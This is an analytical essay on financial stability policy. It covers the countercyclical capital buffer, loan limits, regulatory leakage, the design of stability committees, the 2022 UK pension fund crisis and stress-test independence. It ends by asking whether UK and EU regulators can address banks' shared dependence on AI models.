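Good supervision of every bank can still leave the system exposed. If banks all plan to raise cash by selling the same bonds, they have the same problem as the forty banks that all planned to call one staffing agency. The Fed's review of SVB considered risks to individual firms and left out the system-wide factors that the Fed said "proved critical" after the bank failed.

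The countercyclical capital buffer, which authorities raise in credit booms and release in crises, is the main international tool for a risk that grows across all banks together. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) provides a formula as a starting point. The committee, which brings together bank supervisors from many countries, bases it on the credit-to-GDP gap:

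$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{\text{credit}}{\text{GDP}} - \text{trend}$$

Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, including from lenders other than banks. Banks can suffer when such a boom ends even if other lenders caused it. The trend is a smoothed average of the ratio's past values, with more weight on recent ones. The guide for the buffer, as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are), is

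$$\text{buffer} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if gap} \le 2 \\[4pt] 2.5 \times \dfrac{\text{gap} - 2}{8} & \text{if } 2 < \text{gap} < 10 \\[4pt] 2.5 & \text{if gap} \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide gives 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra £1.25 billion of capital.

The committee chose the gap because it had risen well before most serious crises, and more smoothly than indicators such as share prices or bank profits. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single indicator and groups the criticisms into three questions: whether it suits the buffer's purpose, how well it predicts crises, especially in emerging economies, and how accurately anyone can measure it. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III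 Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, adds that in a sample of EU countries the gap was not always the best guide to the capital banks would need to cover their loan losses.

One problem is that the gap can widen because the economy shrinks. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 148%, so the gap is 2 points and the guide gives zero. A recession then cuts GDP by 5% while credit stays the same. The ratio rises to almost 158%, and if the trend hardly moves, the guide jumps to nearly the full 2.5%. An authority that followed the guide would require more capital during a recession, when banks need to use the capital they already have.

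The trend is also a problem because a long boom pulls it upwards. Credit may then stay below trend for years after a crash, causing the formula to miss the start of a new build-up.

The Basel Committee therefore tells authorities to use judgement, look at other indicators and explain their decisions. The ECB (2019) calls this "guided discretion". In practice, authorities seem to rely more on their discretion than on the guidance. Döme and Sigmund's *From Official Guidelines to Practice* finds that European authorities follow neither the Basel formula nor the indicators the European Systemic Risk Board recommends.

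The committee wants the buffer to give banks enough capital to keep lending through a crisis. If the buffer also makes credit more expensive and slows the boom, the committee considers that a side benefit.

### Britain used the buffer and America did not

In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down the economy, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut the British buffer from 1% to zero with immediate effect and cancelled a planned rise to 2%. In December 2021 it announced a return to 1%, and in July 2022 it announced a rise to 2%, giving banks about a year's notice each time. Nobody can tell how much the cut helped lending, because the government was guaranteeing business loans at the same time.

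The pandemic did not follow a credit boom, so a capital buffer tied strictly to excess credit might have been empty when it struck. Britain treats 2% as the neutral rate for ordinary times. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee kept that rate in December 2025, although household and company debt was low (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2025). It kept the rate again in March 2026 (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026) and in July (A&O Shearman, *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 Financial Stability Report*, 2026). The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) now explicitly permits a neutral rate above zero.

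The Fed adopted its own framework in 2016 and had not raised the American buffer above zero by the end of 2024. Under that framework, the rate rises only when risks to the financial system are meaningfully above normal. In March 2019, the Fed's Board voted to keep the buffer at zero, with only Governor Lael Brainard dissenting. Large American banks must hold capital for other reasons, so their total may not be low, but the Fed cannot lower a buffer that is already at zero. A higher buffer would not have affected SVB, because the American buffer applies only to larger banks.

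The different records may partly reflect inaction bias, authorities' tendency to delay because the downsides of acting are visible now while the benefits are uncertain and late. American officials have to declare that times are abnormal before they can act, which banks will dispute, whereas British officials need a reason to depart from the 2% default. An authority that doubts it will recognise a boom in time has good reason to choose the British default, though it then imposes the cost of the extra capital in quiet years too.

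Banks may cut lending rather than use the capital buffers they are required to hold, for fear that investors will see them as weak. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England announced reforms to make buffers easier to use and release.

### Limits on what people may borrow

A system-wide authority can also restrict risky loans directly. A loan-to-value limit stops a family from borrowing more than, say, 90% of the price of a house, so that the lender can recover its money if prices fall a little. A limit on debt relative to income, like Britain's limit on large mortgages, makes the family less likely to struggle to pay. The Basel Committee recommends considering such tools when excessive borrowing is confined to one sector. It thinks targeted measures are easier to carry out than broad ones, so they could reduce inaction bias.

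Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017), in *The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies*, compared 119 countries between 2000 and 2013. Countries that used more system-wide tools had slower growth in credit, particularly to households. The link was weaker in countries with more developed and open financial systems, where borrowers have more alternatives. Greater use of the tools also came with more borrowing from abroad, which suggests that some borrowers got around them.

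Their measure records which tools a country has, so a strict limit counts the same as one that hardly affects anyone. In *Digging Deeper*, Alam and colleagues (2019) assembled a larger database covering 134 countries from 1990 to 2016, including the numerical limits on loan-to-value ratios. They found that tightening the limits substantially reduced household borrowing. But each additional point of tightening had less effect when the change was large, and where limits were already strict, further tightening reduced credit less and hurt household spending more.

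Both studies have a problem that also affects research on interest rates. Authorities tend to tighten when credit is booming, which can make a useful limit look like a failure. Alam and colleagues try to correct for this by comparing countries that tightened with countries that seemed equally likely to tighten but did not. This method can only account for differences that appear in the data.

Later work has supported the overall pattern. *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020) combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average, the tools reduced credit, but their effects on house prices were weaker and less certain. The paper also found clear evidence of leakage, in which a risky activity moves to firms outside the regulatory perimeter after a rule tightens.

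*The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies* (Acharya et al., 2022) uses data on individual loans to examine who bore the burden of Ireland's 2015 limits on mortgage loan-to-value and loan-to-income ratios. Banks lent less to people on low incomes and more to people on high incomes, and moved lending from cities to rural areas. House prices grew more slowly in the most overheated markets, as the central bank had hoped. But the banks most affected by the limits also took more risk in company loans and securities, which the rules did not cover.

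Most of this research measures credit or house prices. It is reasonable to expect fewer crises where reckless borrowing is rarer, but crises are too rare, and the limits too new in most countries, for anyone to have tested this directly. The evidence that these limits restrain a build-up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prevent crises.

### Where the risky loans went

Ireland's banks took on other risks, but risky lending can also shift to other lenders. In March 2013, the Fed and two other American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. They warned banks that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, tax and similar deductions) would raise concerns in most industries.

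Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that banks changed little at first. After the regulators clarified their expectations in November 2014, the largest and most closely supervised banks cut back on leveraged loans. Lenders that the regulators did not oversee, such as investment firms, took over much of the business.

The new lenders were not obviously more reckless than the banks, and if they had relied on patient investors, the banking system might have become safer. But they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for these loans. A bank that had stopped lending to an indebted company could still lose money if that company defaulted, because the bank had lent to the firm that now held the loan. Kim, Plosser and Santos conclude that the guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending but that its effect on system-wide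 risk is much less clear.

The banks' supervisors could have asked where the loans had gone, since part of the money still came from the banks they examined. But they would have needed authority over the new lenders, or a rule that applied to every leveraged loan regardless of who made it, to limit the loans, and guidance gave them neither. In 2017, the GAO decided that the guidance was a rule Congress could overturn, and the following year the Fed publicly confirmed that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law.

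## Central bank, separate agency or committee

An authority with powers over both banks and investment firms could have followed the leveraged loans from one to the other. A government that wants such a system-wide authority can give the job to its central bank, create a separate agency, or form a committee of its existing authorities.

Many of the arguments come from an older debate about whether the body that sets interest rates should also supervise banks. The standard reference is Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1995), *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?* An earlier working paper, *Institutional Separation Between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies* (1993), sets out the reasoning at length. About half the countries it lists combined the two jobs in the central bank, and the rest separated them. Countries close to the British tradition tended to combine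 them, while countries close to the German tradition tended to separate them.

### The arguments for joining and separating

The main argument for separation is that a central bank responsible for the health of banks may keep interest rates too low to protect them. Suppose a lender holds old mortgages that pay 6%. If the central bank raises rates to 10% to stop inflation, the lender soon pays its depositors more than it earns. Goodhart and Schoenmaker say American savings and loan associations had this problem and that their weakness affected the Fed's decisions. They add that many people believe Paul Volcker, then the Fed's chairman, came under pressure in 1982 to give up his method of fighting inflation, partly because high rates endangered the largest banks.

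Defending a currency can require much higher rates. If speculators see a 25% chance that a currency will lose 10% of its value within a week, they expect to gain 2.5% by selling it. To cancel that gain, a week's interest would have to be 2.5%, or 130% a year. Some overnight rates reached 500% when speculators attacked several European currencies in the autumn of 1992. Goodhart and Schoenmaker mention a rumour that fear for certain London institutions was a reason, though probably a minor one, why Britain let the pound float.

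Such cases are hard to confirm because the discussions happen inside central banks. Moving supervision out of the central bank does not remove the dilemma, since someone still has to weigh inflation against the danger to banks. Goodhart and Schoenmaker suggest that a single authority may do this better where the conflict is serious. They describe a Danish case in which the central bank lent to a struggling bank and the supervisor then closed it, apparently without consulting the central bank.

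Another argument for separation is that supervision can damage a central bank's reputation. Supervisors rarely get credit for preventing crises but get blamed for those that happen. According to Goodhart and Schoenmaker, after the fraud-ridden bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, people at the Bank of England began to regard the possibility of losing its supervisory role "with some equanimity, or even relief". A central bank discredited by a bank failure might also find it harder to convince the public that it will control inflation.

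Separation also avoids concentrating power in unelected officials. This matters more for a system-wide authority than for an ordinary bank supervisor, because its tools, such as caps on large mortgages, affect who can buy a house. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, discuss the concern that central banks making such choices could become political targets and lose their independence over interest rates. They also cite the International Monetary Fund's opposite view, that a prominent role for the central bank protects system-wide policy from politicians who would delay it.

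The arguments for having the central bank supervise banks are mostly about information and speed. A central bank already forecasts the economy, and it often has to decide within hours whether a bank that asks for an emergency loan is sound. Goodhart and Schoenmaker conclude that completely separating the two roles would be difficult because the central bank is generally the only source of immediate funding. But they also found, in a survey of 104 bank failures, that taxpayers were paying for more of the rescues. A government that pays will want control over supervision, which favours an agency closer to ministers.

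The statistical evidence gives little support to the fear of higher inflation. An early comparison found that central banks with supervisory duties had worse inflation records, but Goodhart and Schoenmaker point out that many of those banks also took orders from finance ministries on interest rates. *The architecture of supervision* (2019) found no link, across a large set of countries, between combining the jobs and unstable prices or financial systems. Governments choose these arrangements for their own reasons, so the absence of a link doesn't prove that the choice has no effect. Whelan's *Should Monetary Policy be Separated From Banking Supervision?* (2012) went further and called the arguments for separation weak. He wrote it for the European Union, after a financial crisis had turned opinion strongly towards central banks.

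### Britain separated the jobs and then rejoined them

In 1993 Goodhart and Schoenmaker noticed signs of a political bargain in which central banks would gain independence over interest rates and give up supervision. Britain made roughly this exchange in 1997. The government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates and then moved bank supervision to a new Financial Services Authority (FSA), as Goodhart (1999) recounts in *Recent Developments in Central Banking*.

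Ten years later the new arrangement faced its first bank run. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, raised most of its money from investors rather than depositors, and in August 2007 those investors stopped lending. The FSA supervised the bank, the Bank of England could lend to it, and the Treasury had to approve the use of public money. The Bank of England worried that a rescue would encourage other banks to take risks. On 13 September, before the authorities announced anything, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency help. Deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so customers had good reason to withdraw their savings. They queued for days, until the Chancellor promised to guarantee all deposits.

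The three authorities that had to agree on a response to Northern Rock were certainly slow, and critics of splitting responsibility usually cite the case as their main example. But the FSA later admitted that it had supervised the bank poorly, and a supervisor inside the central bank could have made the same mistakes. The split did not create the weak deposit insurance either.

Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013. It returned bank supervision to the Bank of England and gave the Financial Policy Committee legal powers over system-wide risk. A separate regulator took over conduct and consumer protection. The Treasury has a non-voting seat on the Financial Policy Committee. The governor chairs both that committee and the Monetary Policy Committee. This overlap addresses the concern about information better than the concern about concentrated power.

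### Which arrangements lead to action

After 2008 most governments chose committees. Edge and Liang counted 47 financial stability committees among 58 countries, up from 12 before the crisis. They asked whether a committee's design affects the use of the countercyclical capital buffer. Only 13 of the committees had all four features they looked for, which were a basis in law, a single chair, a voting procedure, and some means of prompting action, such as the right to demand that a regulator comply or explain.

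Edge and Liang then used a logit model to estimate the chance that a country's buffer stood above zero in a given year, using data on 54 countries from 2015 to 2019. The model takes account of credit growth, economic growth, inflation and the severity of the country's last banking crisis. The table gives its estimates for an otherwise average country, first with average credit growth and then with credit growth one standard deviation higher for two years.

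| Arrangement | Average credit growth | Fast credit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in the strongest group | 21% | 50% |
| Committee in the weakest group | 7% | 18% |
| Committee or finance ministry sets the buffer | 50% | 73% |

In related estimates, the chance of using the buffer was about 18% where the central bank set it or formally advised on it, and 13% where a separate bank regulator set it. A strong committee with two member agencies had a 50% chance of using it, compared with 12% for one with five. Committees of more than three agencies were less likely to use it than a single authority.

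These percentages look more precise than they are. Only 14 countries had used the buffer, and only six gave a committee or ministry the power to set it. Britain and France are the only countries in the strongest group whose committees set the buffer themselves. When Edge and Liang leave these two out, the effect of a strong committee shrinks and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

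A country that went through a bad crisis might both create a strong committee and use the buffer readily, even if the committee made no difference. Edge and Liang try to rule this out by controlling for the public cost of bank rescues or the peak share of bad loans, and by modelling the choice of committee and the use of the buffer together. The effect remains, though neither method can measure a country's determination directly. They don't claim that the countries that raised the buffer were right to do so. The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), reports the same pattern.

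*The Macroprudential Framework* (Lim, Krznar and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study, seems to favour central banks. It measured how long authorities in 39 countries took to respond with system-wide tools, and countries that gave the central bank an important role responded sooner. But countries also seemed to respond sooner when their monetary policy was constrained. A country with a fixed exchange rate, for example, cannot freely raise interest rates to cool a housing boom, so its central bank has a strong reason to limit mortgages instead. The need for another tool could explain the faster responses, whoever held the mandate. The study also used arrangements from 2011, before many committees existed, and Edge and Liang note that emerging economies dominated the sample.

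In *Interagency Coordination Bodies and the Speed of Prudential Policy Responses*, Brei and Gadanecz (2025) timed 100 measures that relaxed rules for banks and markets in 56 countries during the pandemic in 2020. Countries with committees relaxed firm-level rules about 20 days sooner, after allowing for differences such as population density and the readiness of the health system. After 100 days, the chance that a given firm-level requirement had been relaxed was 44% in countries with committees and 27% in the others. For system-wide tools, they found no reliable advantage for committees, and countries with more involved central banks responded more slowly.

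This result conflicts with that of Lim and colleagues, but the two studies examined different tasks. Tightening rules during a boom provokes more opposition than loosening them in an obvious emergency. The studies also classify countries differently. Edge and Liang count Britain's Financial Policy Committee as a committee, while Brei and Gadanecz treat the central bank as in charge there. A central bank with a powerful committee inside it can therefore be used as evidence for either side of the argument.

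The studies give stronger support for small bodies with real powers than for placing them in any particular institution. Such bodies are rare. In *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, Edge and Liang (2017) found that only two of the 41 committees then existing could direct countercyclical action, and only 11 could tell another agency to follow a recommendation or explain why it had not. They later concluded that governments had cared more about political legitimacy, and about not adding to the power of strong central banks, than about whether the committees could act.

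### The American council and the European board

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators, including the Fed, have votes. Unlike the Financial Policy Committee, it can put an individual financial firm that is not a bank under the Fed's supervision, if two-thirds of the voting members agree, including the Treasury Secretary.

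The council used this power on four firms: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm. None is still subject to it.

| Firm | Brought under Fed supervision | How it left |
|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | 2013 | Sold most of its business; released in 2016 |
| AIG | 2013 | Released in 2017 |
| Prudential | 2013 | Released in 2018 |
| MetLife | 2014 | Won in court in 2016; the government dropped its appeal in 2018 |

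GE Capital's release may be a success, because the company became much smaller and less dangerous to others. AIG had also shrunk since its rescue in 2008. MetLife won because a judge found that the council had ignored the cost of designation to the company and departed from its own guidance. Prudential had changed less than GE Capital, and its release had more to do with a different view of the risk.

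The council has also repeatedly changed the conditions for using its power. In 2019 it decided to look first at risky activities across an industry, and to single out a firm only after weighing costs against benefits and judging how likely the firm was to get into trouble. It dropped those requirements in 2023 and proposed new guidance in 2026. Each revision followed a change of president. A chair who belongs to the government gives the council democratic authority, but firms can hope that the next election will free them from supervision.

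The European Union took a softer approach with the European Systemic Risk Board, which began work in 2011. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and national central banks and supervisors are members. Its scope includes insurers and pension funds as well as banks. The board can publish warnings and make recommendations, which recipients must either follow or explain why they have not. It cannot issue binding orders.

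This can take years, as it did in Germany. In 2019 the board warned Germany about rising house prices and lending, and about gaps in the country's powers to limit mortgages. The German regulator announced tougher capital requirements for banks in January 2022, a few months before house prices peaked. The pandemic explains part of the delay. Germany cancelled a small planned capital buffer in 2020 to keep banks lending, and a board with binding powers might have hesitated too.

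### The pension fund crisis of 2022

The British design faced its hardest test in September 2022. Many pension funds had promised retirement incomes whose present value rises when long-term interest rates fall. To protect themselves, they bought long-dated British government bonds (gilts), which also gain value when rates fall, and borrowed to buy more than they could afford outright. This approach is called liability-driven investment.

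Suppose such a fund has £100 of its own money, borrows £200 and buys £300 of gilts. If long-term rates rise by one percentage point and the gilts lose a fifth of their value, the fund has £240 of gilts and £40 of its own money. Its gilts are now worth six times its own money instead of three. To return to the original ratio, it must either raise £40 in new cash or sell half of its gilts, and use the money to repay debt. When many funds sell at the same time, gilt prices fall further and force more sales.

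This began to happen after 23 September, when the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Funds shared by many small pension schemes had the worst trouble because they could not collect cash from the trustees quickly enough. The Bank of England started buying long-dated gilts on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion of them by 14 October.

Buying gilts pushes long-term interest rates down, the opposite of what the Bank of England's monetary policy was meant to do. On 22 September its Monetary Policy Committee had raised interest rates to fight inflation and approved a programme of gilt sales, which push long-term rates up. Observers could reasonably ask whether the Bank had given up on inflation or was helping the government to borrow.

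The Bank of England handled this conflict by keeping the purchases separate and temporary. The Financial Policy Committee recommended action, the Bank's executives designed the purchases, and the Treasury agreed to cover any loss. The Monetary Policy Committee was informed but did not vote. The Bank postponed its gilt sales by about a month, raised interest rates again in early November, and had sold the emergency purchases by mid-January. The purchases, at £19.3 billion, were also only about 2% of the gilts it already held for monetary policy. In this case, the joint mandate did not lead to easy money as feared, but the conflict lasted only two weeks, and one lasting two years would be a tougher test.

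Only the central bank could have created that much money at such short notice, which fits Goodhart and Schoenmaker's argument about immediate funding. A separate stability agency would have had to ask the Bank of England for the money.

Prevention had gone less well. In 2018 the Financial Policy Committee had pointed out that pension funds were borrowing through these strategies and would need cash if interest rates rose. The Pensions Regulator surveyed large schemes the following year. The funds held some cash and other assets in reserve, but only enough for smaller and slower moves in gilt prices than those that occurred.

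The committee could not simply order them to hold more. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the trustees but had no duty to protect the financial system. Another regulator oversaw the investment managers, and most of the funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, under foreign supervisors. But the committee could have recommended tougher standards to the British regulators years earlier, so the limits of its authority are only part of the explanation. Long-term rates had also been falling for decades, and a large, sudden rise seemed unlikely.

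In March 2023 the committee recommended that the funds be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. It also asked for the Pensions Regulator to have a remit to consider financial stability. The Irish and Luxembourg authorities set their own minimum of three points in 2024. Authorities could have taken these measures before the crisis. The measures would have prevented it, but they would also have reduced pension funds' investment returns somewhat, and few people expected a disaster.

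### Remedies for inaction bias

Authorities may delay acting because the costs are immediate and the benefits distant. Brei and Gadanecz point out that authorities with several goals and few tools may also delay because they fear side effects. Committees can reduce delay because members put pressure on one another, or increase it because each member can blame the others.

Authorities are meant to publish risk indicators in advance so that outsiders can ask why they have not acted when the indicators rise. But a poor indicator also gives an authority an excuse not to act. In Edge and Liang's data, the credit-to-GDP gap, the official guide for the countercyclical buffer, did not help predict whether countries used the buffer. The average gap was −7.9 in countries that had raised the buffer and −6.3 in those that had not, so following the guide strictly would have meant waiting in both groups.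 Recent credit growth was a much better predictor. An authority should therefore publish several indicators and revise them when they stop working.

A comply-or-explain power works differently, because it forces a particular agency to answer in public. One case suggests that even the threat of using it can be effective. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, abandoned a reform of money market funds because most of its commissioners opposed it. These funds promise investors quick access to their cash and had suffered a run in 2008. The Financial Stability Oversight Council then published draft recommendations that would have required the commission to adopt new standards or explain its refusal. The commission passed its own reform in 2014.

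That reform did not prevent another run on the funds in March 2020, when the Fed had to step in. It may have made the run worse. Funds could now block withdrawals once their ready cash fell below a certain level, which gave investors a reason to leave before that happened. The council had got a reluctant commission to act but could not make it choose a good rule.

Fixed review dates stop an authority from putting off a decision indefinitely. Edge and Liang find that strong committees affected the countercyclical buffer, which authorities review regularly. The committees had no clear effect on the extra capital required of the largest banks, which regulators set largely once, by a prescribed method. Edge and Liang suggest that repeated decisions give a committee more chances to influence the outcome. Regular reviews do not guarantee action, however, as the Fed reviews its countercyclical buffer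 at least once a year but has not used it.

The 2018 warning about pension funds lacked most of these features, including a deadline and a named agency that had to respond. If the Financial Policy Committee had told the Pensions Regulator to set a minimum standard by the end of 2019 or publish its reasons for refusing, the regulator could still have refused, but Parliament and the press would have had a document to ask about.

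### Independence and bank stress tests

A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a hypothetical disaster, such as a deep recession with 10% unemployment. Nathan Barnard, who studied these tests for lessons about regulating AI, argues that central banks' independence was critical to their success. In a podcast interview, he suggested that AI might need similar institutions, staffed by technical experts and independent of the government in power. He thought the comparison was useful but did not want to overstate it, and he doubted such a body could cope if AI systems began improving themselves very rapidly.

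Barnard's best evidence is a contrast between the Fed and OFHEO, the small agency that regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed American home loans. Both companies passed OFHEO's stress test comfortably and then needed about $190 billion of public money to stay solvent. House prices fell by 13% in the test's most severe scenario, but by 18% in reality. OFHEO had also not updated its model since creating it. The Fed changed its scenarios every year and kept its models secret so that banks could not prepare for the exact test.

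OFHEO was certainly exposed to pressure, because Congress controlled its budget and the two companies lobbied Congress hard. The Fed, by contrast, funds itself. But OFHEO may have failed to update its model for a narrower reason. By Barnard's own account, the law required it to give the companies full details of any change. An independent agency might have been just as slow under the same requirement, and even a less independent one might have done better if it had been free to change its model.

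When the Fed ran its 2009 stress test, which Barnard credits with restoring confidence in American banks, the Treasury also promised capital to any bank that failed and could not raise the money privately. Investors could believe bad results because they knew the Treasury would cover the shortfall. That promise came from the elected government, so the Fed's independence alone cannot explain the result.

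His European comparison has a similar weakness. A regulatory agency ran tests in 2010 and 2011 and passed banks that soon needed rescuing. The European Central Bank's 2014 test was more convincing, but the central bank also inspected the banks' loans that year, which the agency had no power to do. Barnard accepts that the effect of the change is very hard to isolate and that this case is more about competence than political interference.

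Independence probably helps an authority to publish unwelcome results. But OFHEO's case suggests that an authority also needs secure funding and the freedom to revise its tests. A legislature can grant both to a separate agency or a central bank, and can also take them away. In October 2025, after banks had sued over the secrecy of its stress tests, the Fed proposed to publish its models and invite comments before making major changes to them.

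## Who can act on AI dependence and correlated failure now

An independent, well-funded authority can do little about a risk if it has no legal power over the companies involved. To limit dependence or correlated failure, an authority needs to know how many organisations rely on the same AI model, be able to order a change, and have jurisdiction over the model's developer. In early December 2026, no authority in Britain, the European Union or the United States appeared to meet all three conditions for any model. Financial regulators had the best information about who relies on whom, while the EU's AI Office had the strongest powers over developers.

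### Britain's list of critical suppliers

Since 2023, British law has allowed the Treasury to designate a supplier to the financial sector as a critical third party. Three regulators then oversee it: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the Bank's arm for supervising banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They can make rules for the supplier, demand information and investigate. Designated suppliers must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026).

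UK financial regulators began overseeing four critical third parties on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. The nine companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

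HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) limits the oversight to systemic services that a company provides to finance. That oversight therefore may not cover the AI models that Google develops, or the other developers' models that banks can reach through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The regulators can ask Google how its data centres would survive a power cut, but they can ask how it tests a new version of its Gemini model only if that model counts as part of a systemic service. The public list doesn't show whether it does, because it names companies rather than services.

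Britain took a long time to get this far. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk since 2017, and in 2021 it concluded that reliance on a few providers could endanger financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament passed the law in 2023. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but they bind a company only after it is designated (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026), so they applied to nobody for the next 18 months. In October 2025, during that period, a large cloud outage disrupted many financial firms.

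The Treasury could designate an AI developer faster, because it no longer needs a new law. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, asked the Treasury to designate critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. So far it has designated the cloud providers. The committee welcomed the July list of designations but added that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

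The designation criteria include how many financial firms use a supplier and how important its services are to them, so a developer qualifies only once firms already depend on it. Waiting may be reasonable if banks can still switch models easily, since early designation would take up regulators' time and cost the company money. But when a risk builds slowly, a rule on substitutes would be cheapest to meet in the early years.

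Better information could help the Treasury decide when to act. From 2027, financial firms will have to report more about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). The regulators could then count how many banks share a supplier. They will find shared models only if the reports go beyond each bank's direct suppliers. For example, ten banks might buy loan software from ten small vendors that all use the same model.

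### The European list

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, which supervisors can combine to see who relies on whom. In 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities used DORA to designate 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

In December 2026 that list still included no company whose main business is AI. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably qualify in future, but gave no date. An official at Ireland's central bank expected a designation "sooner rather than later", according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. AI companies may be interested partly because official oversight would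 reassure the banks that buy from them.

Designation would let European supervisors inspect a developer, demand information and recommend changes, but not order it to change its model. If the developer refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, they can charge a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. If it ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

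This last power weakens as dependence on the model grows. A supervisor can credibly threaten to make a bank replace the model if the bank could do so within a week. But once forty banks can't process loans without it, the developer knows that an order to stop using it would cause the same damage as an outage.

Supervisors may also have limited power over companies based abroad. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries of American companies, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A developer's European subsidiary may have no say over an update that engineers in California send to customers everywhere. Regulators can at least work together when they oversee the same company. In January 2026, British and EU authorities agreed to share incident reports and risk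 analyses and to coordinate inspections (Mondaq, *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*, 2026). Most of the agreement covers only companies that both sides have designated, so it does not yet help with AI developers.

For now, European financial supervisors can influence AI developers only through the financial firms that use their models. On 31 July 2026, the three European supervisory authorities published their expectations for how financial firms should manage technology risks from the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains that the statement puts no new legal duty on developers, though banks must already include certain terms in their contracts, such as rights to audit a supplier and to be told about incidents. These terms protect each bank separately, so a bank that audits its model's developer learns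 about the service it receives but has no right to know which other banks use it.

The European Securities and Markets Authority and national regulators plan a joint review in 2027 of how financial firms use AI in investment services. It will cover chatbots, tools that support investment decisions, staff training and human oversight, according to Sözcü's *AB'de yapay zekâ devlerine doğrudan finansal denetim gündemde*. If the reviewers also asked which model each tool runs on, they would have a first count of how many tools in that sector share a model.

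### Sound practices, AI agents and stress tests

In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 sound practices as a "menu" for individual firms, but it has no power to impose them. They cover matters such as how to choose a model, monitor its performance and keep people in charge (Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions*, 2026). The practices are not new international standards, but Skadden expects them to influence supervisors and advises firms to maintain a central inventory of their AI systems (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). National supervisors could collect and combine those inventories. The FSB planned to publish a final version of the practices later in the year for the G20.

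The Bank of England has gone further in public. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that its rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed". Reuters, covering the speech on 30 June 2026, reported that the Bank had signalled a need for "bespoke AI regulation" after years of insisting that existing rules were enough. Seers (2026) called this a potential shift. Breeden was more cautious than the report suggests, and did not use the word "bespoke" or propose a particular rule.

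Her suggestions about outages apply more directly to correlated failure. She wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than they have so far, and to improve their tests of its effects. She also asked whether important firms should keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to take over one another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do in 2022.

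Both ideas suit a cyber attack on one bank, which was her most immediate concern. They would work less well if an AI model shared by several banks failed. A bank that took over a rival's customers could not serve them if it depended on the same model, so the backup has to run on a different one.

The Treasury Committee had also asked the Bank and the FCA in January for stress tests built around AI. By early December 2026, neither appears to have published the results of one. The Bank already tests how firms would cope with cyber attacks and operational failures, and Breeden described experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements that test whether AI agents trading in a simulated market herd, meaning that they all buy or sell together. To test dependence instead, supervisors could tell every bank on the same morning that a certain model had stopped working, and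 check whether the banks' plans for the following week relied on the same staffing agency.

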